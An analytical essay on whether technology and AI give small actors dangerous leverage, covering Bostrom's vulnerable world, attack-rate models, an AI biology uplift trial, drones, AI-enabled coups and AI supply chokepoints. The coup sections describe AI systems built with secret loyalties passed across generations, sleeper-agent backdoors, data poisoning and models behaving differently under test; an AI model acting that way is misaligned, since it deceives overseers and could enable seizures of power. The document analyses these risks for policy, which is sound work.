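*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology.

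Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Suppose Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to explain why, which would have spread the secret. A government ban on nuclear physics would have left thousands of suspended physicists wondering what the danger was. The method would eventually have got out, and Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and curious people would have destroyed many cities. Real nuclear bombs need material that is very hard to produce, which Bostrom considers lucky because nobody knew it when the research began.

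Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He assumes that states cannot reliably stop every individual from breaking the law, that countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and that people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly.

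A weapon can be a black ball because it is very easy to use or because it is very destructive. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same five people could instead make a biological weapon that would kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. His threshold is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people. Reaching it would take about 1,200 bombs that each killed a million people, but might take only one release of a weapon that spreads by itself.

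Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. (His proposed remedies, which include far more surveillance, raise separate problems.) The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of claims that the world is already becoming more vulnerable in this way. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post replying to Bostrom, he says he has yet to see data showing a rise in the damage small groups can do with guns, bombs, germs, hacking or anything else. He also warns against basing policy on very unlikely extreme cases, much as lawyers say that hard cases make bad law.

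Hanson's objection works well against claims that the danger is already growing. It works less well against Bostrom's hypothesis, because a black ball could appear with no trend beforehand. In the "easy nukes" story, deaths from private violence would have stayed at normal levels until the method leaked. But the story shows only that such a technology is conceivable. To say anything about its likelihood, we need to know how many people could get such a weapon and how many of them would use it.

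### A million people and a very small chance

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, puts these two numbers into a simple model. Sotos is a physician who wanted to know how long civilisations last, partly to explain why astronomers have found no sign of any others. E is the number of people or groups who could end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. Then:

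chance that nobody has done it after y years = (1 − P)^(E × y)

years until the chance of at least one use reaches 50% ≈ 0.7 ÷ (E × P)

If a million people have access and each has a one-in-100-million chance of using it each year, the expected rate is 0.01 uses a year. The chance of at least one use reaches 50% after about 69 years, but it is already 5% after about five. The result changes in proportion to either number:

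| People with access | Yearly chance for each | Expected uses per year | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 | 6,900 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 690 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 69 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 | 0.7 |

To estimate how large E could become, Sotos counted the people who published papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He found more than 1.5 million names, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. These people could perhaps use a dangerous new technique if somebody discovered one. The figure does not mean they can end civilisation now, and Sotos puts E for the world at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

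The number of people with access may also grow. If it starts at a million and grows by 2% a year, the 69 years fall to 43. If it doubles every five years, as it might when a tool rapidly gets cheaper, they fall to 17.

Nobody knows P, and we can infer little about it from a long period without disaster. Suppose 100,000 people had been able to cause a catastrophe for 20 years and none had done so. If each had a one in 670,000 chance of causing one each year, there would still be a 5% probability of seeing no catastrophes in that time. A million people with that chance would cause 1.5 catastrophes a year on average.

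Uncertainty about P for the whole population makes the forecast a little less grim. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody would ever use the weapon and a 50% chance that people are twice as likely to use it as we thought. The average P is unchanged, but the probability of at least one use within 69 years falls from 50% to 37.5%. Sotos says that letting P vary around the same average would shorten a civilisation's expected life. That is true of variation between individuals, but not of uncertainty about the whole population, and the effect is tiny when the chances are so small.

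The model also assumes that people act independently. If would-be attackers always worked in groups of ten, the same number of them would carry out a tenth as many attacks, and the 69 years would become 690. Imitation would shorten that time. Bostrom expects one attack to give other people the idea, so an attack that failed or did limited damage could make the next more likely.

Motives are not constant either. Learning to do advanced biology takes years, which probably puts off many impulsive people. But a determined person may learn it in order to cause harm, and Sotos notes that if one person is certain to act, the other million are irrelevant. P also includes accidents. Harris pointed out that disasters can come from negligence and incompetence as well as malice, and Persson and Savulescu agreed.

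The model's most questionable assumption is that every attempt succeeds and that the first success ends civilisation. If only one attempt in 100 worked, the 69 years would become 6,900, and an average of 99 failures would come first, giving governments plenty of warning. Sotos replies that people might find a long series of different attacks, each needing its own defence, and that a defence helps only if it is already in place. Better defences would still reduce E, because his model counts only people who could get past them.

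An attack may also do terrible damage without killing everyone. Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper (2013), in which each of ten billion people has the means to attack and a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so each year, and an attack kills half the population on average. Humanity still lasts 8,000 years, presumably because a smaller population contains fewer attackers. With the same two numbers, Sotos's formula predicts that civilisation would last about six hours. Most people would hardly recognise the society of Cooper's survivors as a civilisation, but the difference shows how much these estimates depend on the damage one successful attack can do.

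The model is useful for showing that a tiny fraction of a large population can matter. But both of its inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, so we can't use it to tell whether the danger is 70 or 7,000 years away.

### A rich cult that failed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is the best-known private group to have seriously tried to kill on a huge scale. By the early 1990s it had thousands of members, hundreds of millions of dollars in assets, its own laboratories and trained scientists on its staff. It tried several times to attack people with biological weapons, but there are no recorded deaths from those attacks.

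In March 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. The usual count is thirteen deaths, and thousands more people needed treatment. The attack killed far fewer people than the cult had hoped, though it had spent much more than the September 2001 hijackers.

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, a forum post, argues that Aum failed because it didn't understand its weapons well enough, not because it lacked money. It claims that with better technical advice the weapons would have been "many orders of magnitude more lethal", and that capable AI could supply such advice. The explanation is plausible, since money was clearly not the main obstacle, but the claim about lethality is much less certain. Aum already employed scientists, so it may have lacked practical skill, which is harder to get from written answers. The cult also had to work in secret, under leaders who ran research poorly.

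In Sotos's model, Aum had a P close to 1 but did not belong in E. Aum is good evidence that some organised groups would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one. Bostrom notes that al-Qaeda also tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. The two groups' failures are good evidence that getting such weapons was hard in the 1990s, even with money and several years to spend. They are weaker evidence about today, because there have been so few serious attempts and biological tools have since become cheaper.

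### Beginners in a laboratory

If lack of expertise was the obstacle, AI might remove it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The study was designed to measure *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with a tool than without it.

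The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone on five practical tasks, three of which formed a core sequence modelling virus production. The exercise didn't involve a dangerous pathogen. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their results did not know who had used AI.

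Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though chance could explain this difference. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across the four main tasks, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group.

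Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made success about a quarter less likely, or more than twice as likely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

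The main result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the sequence. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is stronger evidence against a very large effect. Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to finish, five times the share that did.

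The participants' behaviour partly explains why AI helped so little. They asked the models an average of 23 questions a day, but those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often made mistakes in others, which a beginner may not notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone do a delicate job teaches more than reading about it.

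If the trial's estimates applied directly to the number of people who could cause a catastrophe, an uplift of 1.42 would reduce the 69 years in Sotos's model to 49. The ends of the interval would give 94 years and 26. These changes are much smaller than those from varying E or P tenfold. But the trial used separate, partly simplified tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. A real group would have to get materials, set up a laboratory, avoid the police and make all the stages work together. AI might help more or less with those jobs than with the tasks in the trial.

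We also learn little from the trial about people like Aum's scientists. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so AI might help a trained person more than a beginner. A small increase in the ability of a few dozen trained people who want to cause harm could matter more than a large increase for millions of harmless beginners.

### When a company can't rule it out

Several AI companies added safeguards in 2025 because their models might have reached the capability thresholds for biology in their safety policies. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as highly capable in biology. It called this a precaution because it had no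 definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

Participants in the trial used Opus 4, so Hong and colleagues and Anthropic were judging the same model. Their conclusions sound different because they looked for different evidence. Hong and colleagues looked for strong evidence that the models helped and found none for the core sequence, while Anthropic looked for strong evidence that its model did not help much and also found none. Nine of the trial's 153 participants succeeded, which is too few to settle either question.

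A threshold judgement therefore reflects a company's caution as well as its model's capability. Companies rely heavily on written tests, and the trial suggests that good results on these can exaggerate how much a model helps a beginner in the laboratory. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which could cause tests to miss dangerous abilities before release. Outsiders can rarely check the tests, and companies have a commercial reason to set their thresholds high.

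Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models, which are considerably more capable than mid-2025 models. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not estimate the worst case, particularly if someone connects a model to specialised biological software or automated equipment. A new trial would need more participants, more time or easier tasks, so that enough people succeed for a difference to show.

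### Cheap drones and expensive targets

Unlike a biological weapon that spreads by itself, a drone destroys roughly what it hits, so causing mass harm with drones takes a great many of them or a target that many people depend on. *AI and Cheap Weapons* says that Russia disabled a third of Ukraine's electrical grid in a week, even though only 20% of its drones got through. Russia also fired many missiles at the grid in that campaign, so the drones did not do this alone. But The Star puts the price of a Shahed drone at $35,000. At one hit for every five launched, each hit costs $175,000, while a large transformer can cost millions.

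Shooting drones down with $3 million missiles, as American forces did, is even more lopsided, but that partly reflects which weapons the defender had when the drones appeared. Ukraine also used machine guns mounted on trucks, and by 2025 its companies were building interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each. At $3,000 each, ten interceptors that miss and an eleventh that hits would together cost less than the Shahed they were sent to stop. The defender also has to pay for radar and trained crews, and needs interceptors wherever an attack might come.

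The gap between the price of the weapons and the value of the targets was much larger in Ukraine's raid on 1 June 2025. Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and attacked several airfields where long-range bombers stood in the open. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion of damage. American officials thought that about 20 had been hit and about ten destroyed. If each drone cost $2,000, all 117 cost $234,000. Even by the American estimate, Russia lost aircraft worth far more, including types it no longer makes.

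The price of the drones excludes most of what the raid required. Ukraine prepared for about 18 months and needed trained pilots, people inside Russia and good intelligence about the airfields. A private group could buy similar drones but would struggle to assemble the rest. The raid is therefore a good example of a smaller state gaining leverage over a larger one, but poor evidence that a few people could do the same. Any group might still find a valuable, unprotected target.

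The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, come closer to a small non-state actor, though in practice they were more like a small state than a small group. They governed millions of people, had thousands of fighters and received weapons from Iran. From late 2023 they attacked more than 100 merchant ships in and around the Red Sea with drones and missiles. They sank only a few, but the danger led many shipping companies to send their vessels round Africa.

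Cheap weapons are also available to the richest armies. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026) summarises a study by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND expects that AI could make large numbers of cheap drones more cost-effective relative to small numbers of advanced weapons, because drones are becoming cheaper and more capable. It still sees important uses for advanced weapons and calls its assessment preliminary. It advises the United States to invest more in weapons cheap enough to lose, and in deception, since AI will also make forces easier to find.

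RAND's argument is about quantity, which usually favours whoever can buy the most. Suppose the price of a drone falls from $10,000 to $1,000. A group with $100,000 can now buy 100 drones instead of ten, but a state with $1 billion can buy a million instead of 100,000, so it can still buy 10,000 times as many as the group. The group gains only if 100 drones can do something that ten could not, such as getting past the few guards at a particular site. A large state cannot station interceptors everywhere, and it is unclear whether it could ever put enough defensive drones in the air to stop a big swarm.

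So far, cheap drones have mostly made it less expensive for states to use force. They have given individuals more power to disrupt than to kill on a large scale. In December 2018, London's Gatwick Airport closed for more than a day after reports of drones, which disrupted the journeys of about 140,000 people. The police never found out who was responsible, and some officers wondered whether there had been a drone at all.

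## Does AI spread leverage widely or concentrate it in a few hands?

AI can spread leverage widely and concentrate it at the same time, because a "small actor" can be either someone with few resources or a handful of people in charge of enormous resources. Cheap AI gives people with few resources skills that once took years to learn, as it did for the novice who used AI to break into more than 600 firewalls. Very capable AI might let the head of an AI company and a few trusted colleagues do without the thousands of employees whose cooperation the company now needs.

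An executive with a $200 billion budget isn't a small actor if leverage means effect divided by resources. But with AI, a decision that used to need many people's consent might need only one person's.

Suppose a million people have one unit of capability each, and one company has a million units. If AI makes each person ten times as capable and the company 100 times as capable, everyone gains, but the company's share of the total rises from 50% to 91%.

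### Cheaper tools and a billion users

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. In July, 22% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. Both figures count light and heavy use alike, so someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts as much as a programmer who runs AI agents all day.

Much of this spread comes from falling prices. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that better algorithms alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the computing power needed falls about 180-fold in five years, and cheaper chips lower the cost further. Using a model can also be cheap. In tests that the NCSC reported in March 2026, the best public model completed more than half of a simulated attack on a company's network, and a full attempt cost about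 £65.

The cost of training the most capable models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so the newest ones remain out of small actors' reach. But last year's model is good enough for many purposes. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can now get a decent draft of a letter to a landlord. The landlord can use the same model, but gains less from it if he already had a lawyer. Where a fixed level of skill is enough, cheap AI helps the weaker party even if a laboratory has a better model.

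### Using a tool without a say in it

Bargaining power depends on what each side loses if the other walks away. A subscriber who cancels a $20-a-month service loses a useful tool, while the company loses only $20 a month. If a million subscribers cancelled together, the company would lose $240 million a year and might listen. A billion scattered users mostly lack this power, but OpenAI's staff had it in 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave at once.

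The company that makes a model, not its users, decides what the model refuses to do, what it costs and when to withdraw it. Users can switch to a rival or vote for politicians who promise regulation. People with enough skill can change an open-weight model for themselves, but they can't make its developer publish the next one.

The strongest AI models may not be on sale. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned the prime minister about this in a letter published on 30 November 2026. According to Inc. Russia, AISI wrote that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and that some might never reach the market. The number of people using AI is therefore a poor guide to how many control the most powerful models.

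### How a few people might seize a country

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. The people most likely to do this would be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. The argument concerns AI far more capable than today's. Such AI would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers.

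Even dictators have long needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and their power is limited because any of these people may refuse. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but few in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

A plot that needs many people is also hard to hide. If 1,000 people must take part and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the plot has about a 0.004% chance of staying secret. With ten people, the chance is about 90%. Real plotters influence one another, and people may join a coup because they expect it to succeed, so the true difference is probably smaller. But needing more people still makes a plot harder to hide, which fits Jones and Olken's finding that individual leaders matter most where no party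 or legislature restrains them.

AI labour could remove this limit by replacing the people. Forethought calculates that by 2030 one company might run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level AI, which could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people because they would never sleep. The estimate assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as the human brain, which may not happen by 2030 or at all. Robots would also have to improve greatly before they could replace infantry.

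Armies may also be harder to automate than offices. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds in favourable institutional conditions that war may not provide, and that the complexity and uncertainty of conflict have held back military automation since the Cold War. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but better models do not make an enemy predictable. This argument applies less to a coup, because surrounding a parliament is easier than fighting an army of equal strength.

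Forethought adds that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, so plotters would not need a fully automated army. But those battalions succeeded because other forces did not intervene. In a partly automated army, the plotters would still need human soldiers to stand aside, or enough machines to defeat them.

### Whom would the machines obey?

A head of state could openly demand military AI that obeys them. Forethought expects strong pressure for such systems to follow the law as well, but thinks a leader might overcome it, especially during a war. The law is also unclear in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the legislature may each insist that the other is acting illegally. AI that always obeys its commander would then follow the president's orders. To prevent this, officers would have to trust the AI to refuse an order its commander calls legal, and they may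 be reluctant to do so.

This route is fairly visible, because officials have to buy the machines, legislators have to fund them and journalists can ask whom they obey. A secret loyalty built into AI systems would be harder to stop. In Forethought's account, the head of an AI company replaces the staff with obedient AI systems, then tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until the army buys systems that contain it.

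There is some evidence for the first part of this. Researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until they meet a trigger, and found that the hidden behaviour could survive standard safety training. Souly and colleagues showed that 250 documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor. But a model that produces gibberish when triggered is far simpler than one that recognises a good moment for a coup and hides its plans. Forethought concedes that present-day deception is basic and easy to discover, and that it would be hard to give a leading model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing.

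The argument therefore depends on whether hiding a model's loyalty becomes easier more quickly than detecting it. If each of ten rounds of testing had an independent 10% chance of exposing the loyalty, it would have a 35% chance of surviving all ten. It could survive far more often if every round used the same inadequate test. Forethought worries most that outside auditors will have weaker AI than the company they inspect, or too little access to the model's internal workings and training data.

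### Could rivals and institutions stop it?

Exclusive access to the strongest AI would make a secret loyalty easier to hide, and could help plotters in other ways, such as by letting them hack the army's machines. Forethought expects access to narrow. Rising costs, faster progress or a government takeover could leave only one or two leading developers, and managers at each could restrict the most dangerous abilities to a few people and replace researchers with AI.

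Some of this has begun. In August 2026 Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, according to AISI's letter. Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model. The letter relied heavily on companies' own estimates, and AISI acknowledged that shortages of computing power or training data could slow the trend.

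Competition between developers is the best reason to doubt that one group will get far ahead. Several companies make leading models, and the AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind them in hacking. A rival of similar strength could inspect a suspicious model or help a government defend itself.

A short lag behind the leading developer is reassuring only at today's pace of progress. If automated research made the leader's progress ten times faster, the leader would make 40 months' worth of today's progress in four months. Its rivals would probably automate their research too, which would keep the gap smaller, unless the leader automated first or had far more chips. Forethought accepts that a single dominant developer would greatly increase the risk, but still sees a serious risk with several developers.

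A company might also use its AI to build a private army in secret. This seems implausible for a conventional army, which would need factories, materials and a lot of electricity. Forethought suggests that a company could instead build ordinary robot factories openly and quickly convert them to military use when the government challenged it. That plan would be easier to hide, but the company would first have to grow very large without the government taking precautions.

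Courts, legislatures and inspectors could take those precautions, but they too need people who will act independently. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, an Alignment Forum post, imagines leaders using the danger of a coup as an excuse to put their allies in charge of AI laboratories. The commenter raises this idea for consideration without endorsing it.

Forethought calls the risk of an AI-enabled coup "alarmingly high", but nobody has attempted one, and Forethought's detailed cases are invented scenarios. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* reaches similar conclusions, but it relies largely on Forethought's work, so it adds little independent support. The argument gives good reasons to think a coup could become easier if AI gets much more capable, but no reliable way to estimate how likely one is.

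### Losing bargaining power without a coup

People could also lose power gradually, without anybody plotting to take it. If AI can do a job for $20,000 a year, an employer has little reason to pay a person $60,000 for it. The person may keep the job at a lower wage, but a threat to strike will no longer worry the employer much.

The same could happen between citizens and governments. Forethought compares it to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals become less accountable because they don't need their citizens' taxes. Suppose people's wages and spending supply 90% of a government's revenue. If half of those people stop work, the government loses 45% of its revenue. If AI companies later supply 80% of the revenue, the same strike costs the government only 10% of it. Machines might also keep the trains and power stations running during the strike.

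Cheap AI labour would also strengthen governments, because many have legal powers that they rarely use for lack of staff. A tax office that can now audit one business in 100 might be able to audit all of them. That would be fair if it treated everyone alike, but a leader could tell it to audit only opponents. Human tax inspectors might refuse or tell a journalist, but AI systems that obey the leader would do neither.

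The comparison with oil has limits. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its government has stayed accountable. Citizens could also still vote to tax AI companies and share the money. But if three companies supplied most of a government's income, ministers might listen to those companies more than to voters.

This path is easier to believe than a coup in one respect, because it doesn't need secret loyalties or robot soldiers. But it requires AI to replace most human work, and in July 2026 most US firms did not yet report using AI at all. It could also be harder to resist, because each employer and ministry would make an ordinary decision to save money, and rules against coups would not apply.

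### What a chokepoint can block

A small state or firm can have great leverage over the largest AI companies if it holds a *chokepoint*, a step in a supply chain that few actors control and others cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, including those that train leading AI models. The Netherlands has about 18 million people and no leading AI developer, yet its export licences affect how quickly China can make advanced chips.

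The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call the use of such positions *weaponised interdependence*. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that, in this theory, a state at the hub of a global network has two sources of power. It can cut rivals off (the *chokepoint effect*) or watch what passes through (the *panopticon effect*). Farrell and Newman applied the idea to financial messaging and the internet, but it also fits AI. A company that runs a model for customers over the internet can close their accounts, and can see what they ask for, which is how Anthropic caught the hackers it called GTG-1002.

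The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019, largely at the United States' request. The United States had its own leverage, partly because ASML makes the light source for these machines in California. A small state's control over a chokepoint may therefore depend on a larger ally that controls one of the parts.

Blocking a sale can delay a rival, but it can't recover machines the rival already owns or stop people copying software. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with an advanced chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made on older machines by printing some layers in several passes. This method is slower and wastes more chips, so the restriction still hurt, but it also gave China a stronger reason to develop its own machines.

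A buyer has good reason to build a substitute if the expected loss from being cut off exceeds the cost of building one. Suppose losing access would cost a country $100 billion, and the country estimates a 0.1% chance of this each year. Over 20 years, the expected loss is $2 billion, so a $10 billion substitute isn't worth building. If the supplier then cuts off another customer and the country raises its estimate to 1% a year, the expected loss becomes $20 billion and the substitute is worth building. A supplier that uses its leverage against one customer may therefore have less leverage over others later.

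The possibility of losing access to a technology can lead others to build their own, even if nobody cuts them off. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards could still deny the service in a crisis. Russia revived GLONASS, China built BeiDou, and Europe built Galileo despite its decades-long alliance with the United States. Together these systems cost tens of billions of dollars. Fear of losing GPS was one motive, along with national pride and the hope of commercial benefits.

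### Models that another government can switch off

Most states depend on American AI more directly than American companies depend on Dutch machines. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for leading AI and produced all of the top 50 general-purpose models.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including those living in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Reports suggest that officials acted because someone had found a way round the safeguards that limited the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses lost access in the middle of their work, usually with no right to compensation. Two weeks later the government exempted some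 trusted partners, and on 1 July international access to the more widely used model returned with tighter safeguards.

The United States had restricted chip exports before, but legal commentators said this was the first time it had enforced export controls on access to a running model. Chips that have already been delivered keep working after a ban on further sales, but users, even those in an allied country, can lose access within a day to a model that runs on somebody else's computers. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that another country might switch off overnight.

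Few countries could train a replacement. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about five megawatts, while a single cluster for training leading models draws 25 to 35 times as much. Governments that spend heavily on AI often still depend on other countries for another stage of its development. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates has invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but it still uses American chips and has accepted American limits on its cooperation with China.

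Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing open-weight models and keeping enough computers in the country to run them, as a cheaper fallback. They put the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The best models need a lot of hardware. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its Kimi K3. A stored model would slowly fall behind newer ones, but it would still be much better than nothing for sorting security alerts or checking code.

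States at chokepoints might also trade one kind of access for another. In principle, the Netherlands could offer to keep supplying chipmaking machines in return for a guarantee that it won't lose access to American models. But the threat behind such an offer is weak, because a Dutch ministry would miss its AI model within hours, while American companies could go on for years using the chips and machines they already had.

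June 2026 may have been an aberration. Restrictions on copyable software have failed before. The United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and had largely given up by 2000. AI companies also earn more and more from foreign customers and don't want to lose them. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that controls which eventually fail can do real damage first, and that governments tend to reuse powers they have tried once. They admit that they are generalising from a single case, in a draft they released without waiting for peer review.

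### Britain's 17 days without a promise

A second case soon followed, involving AISI, which tests leading models before release under voluntary agreements and has no legal power to demand access. In late September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

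It isn't clear how much access AISI lost. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a letter in which AISI's director said that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, but that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes Anthropic's refusal to the White House request, whereas Business Standard reports that Anthropic gave no explanation. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. The White House had asked for a delay, so Britain might have received some of the models within weeks anyway.

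Britain regained access after its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied the White House. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Losing access would matter because two government trials, described in the same speech, had used leading AI to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in public systems.

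AISI has some leverage because its work is useful. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and its free testing software, Inspect, has users in the American government's own AI institute. But this work doesn't give Britain a chokepoint, because American agencies can test models themselves and anyone can keep using free software they have already downloaded. Britain also can't stop an American company from releasing a model.

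Britain has responded much as Europe did to GPS, by backing a domestic alternative. In November the government backed Fractile, a British firm that designs AI chips, in a funding round worth more than £500 million. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* presents the investment as a way to reduce dependence on "fragile overseas supply chains". The round was large for a start-up, but the four American technology companies that spend the most together invest as much in well under a day. Fractile doesn't make the chips it designs, and Britain has no factory that can make the most advanced ones, so the company will probably rely on a foreign manufacturer, which in turn will rely on ASML.

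## Can leverage be steered towards defence and the public?

Funders, companies and governments can steer leverage towards defence, but the quickest ways to do so usually give more power to whoever controls access. For example, a company that gives its best AI model only to trusted defenders can help them within weeks, but the defenders then depend on that company. Cleaner indoor air and better-maintained software don't create this dependence, but often no one is willing to pay for them.

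### What to build first, and whom to trust

Bostrom proposed *differential technological development* in 2002. He argued that people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, because the order of arrival matters even if they all arrive eventually. Suppose a dangerous laboratory technique is three years away and a vaccine against its products is four years away. Delaying the technique and speeding up the vaccine by six months each would close the gap.

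In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues adapted the idea for governments and research funders. A protective technology may make another technology safer, shield people from it, or replace it with something less risky. For example, a government worried about nuclear accidents could pay for stronger reactor buildings, iodine tablets or wind farms. The approach relies on experts to predict which technologies will protect people, and they can be wrong. Christiano's team hoped that training on human preferences would make AI safer, but the technique also helped start a commercial race.

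Buterin (2025), who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, adds in *d/acc* that protective tools should not require people to hand more power to a central authority. He favours tools such as openly published vaccine recipes, air filters and secure software, and he trusts scattered users and volunteers more than officials. The objection he finds most compelling is that this approach could take decades, while dangerous AI might arrive within a few years.

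As a last resort, Buterin suggests building industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies all approve them every week. A refusal could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, and no army could easily get an exemption. But if each body had an independent 1% chance of failing to sign in any week, the chance of at least one accidental stop within a year would be 79%. Buterin also expects that whatever a supercomputer can do, a laptop will be able to do about five years later, so a pause would only buy time.

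Bostrom's remedies for a vulnerable world need much stronger authorities. Preventive policing would stop individuals from using an easily made weapon of mass destruction, and global governance would stop states from attacking one another or neglecting shared dangers. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound, which computers check. People would have to trust whoever runs the system, and Bostrom acknowledges that it could make tyranny easier to impose and harder to escape.

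*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on governments and large companies. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers, much as they guard material for nuclear weapons, while companies would protect model weights from theft and screen their customers. Under the plan, rival states would also deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at dominance. The plan could fail if a state misjudged a rival's project and started a war, or if better algorithms made the tracked chips unnecessary. Buterin objects to export controls that trust one side and restrict the other, and would prefer equal limits for everyone.

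### Who should hold the keys?

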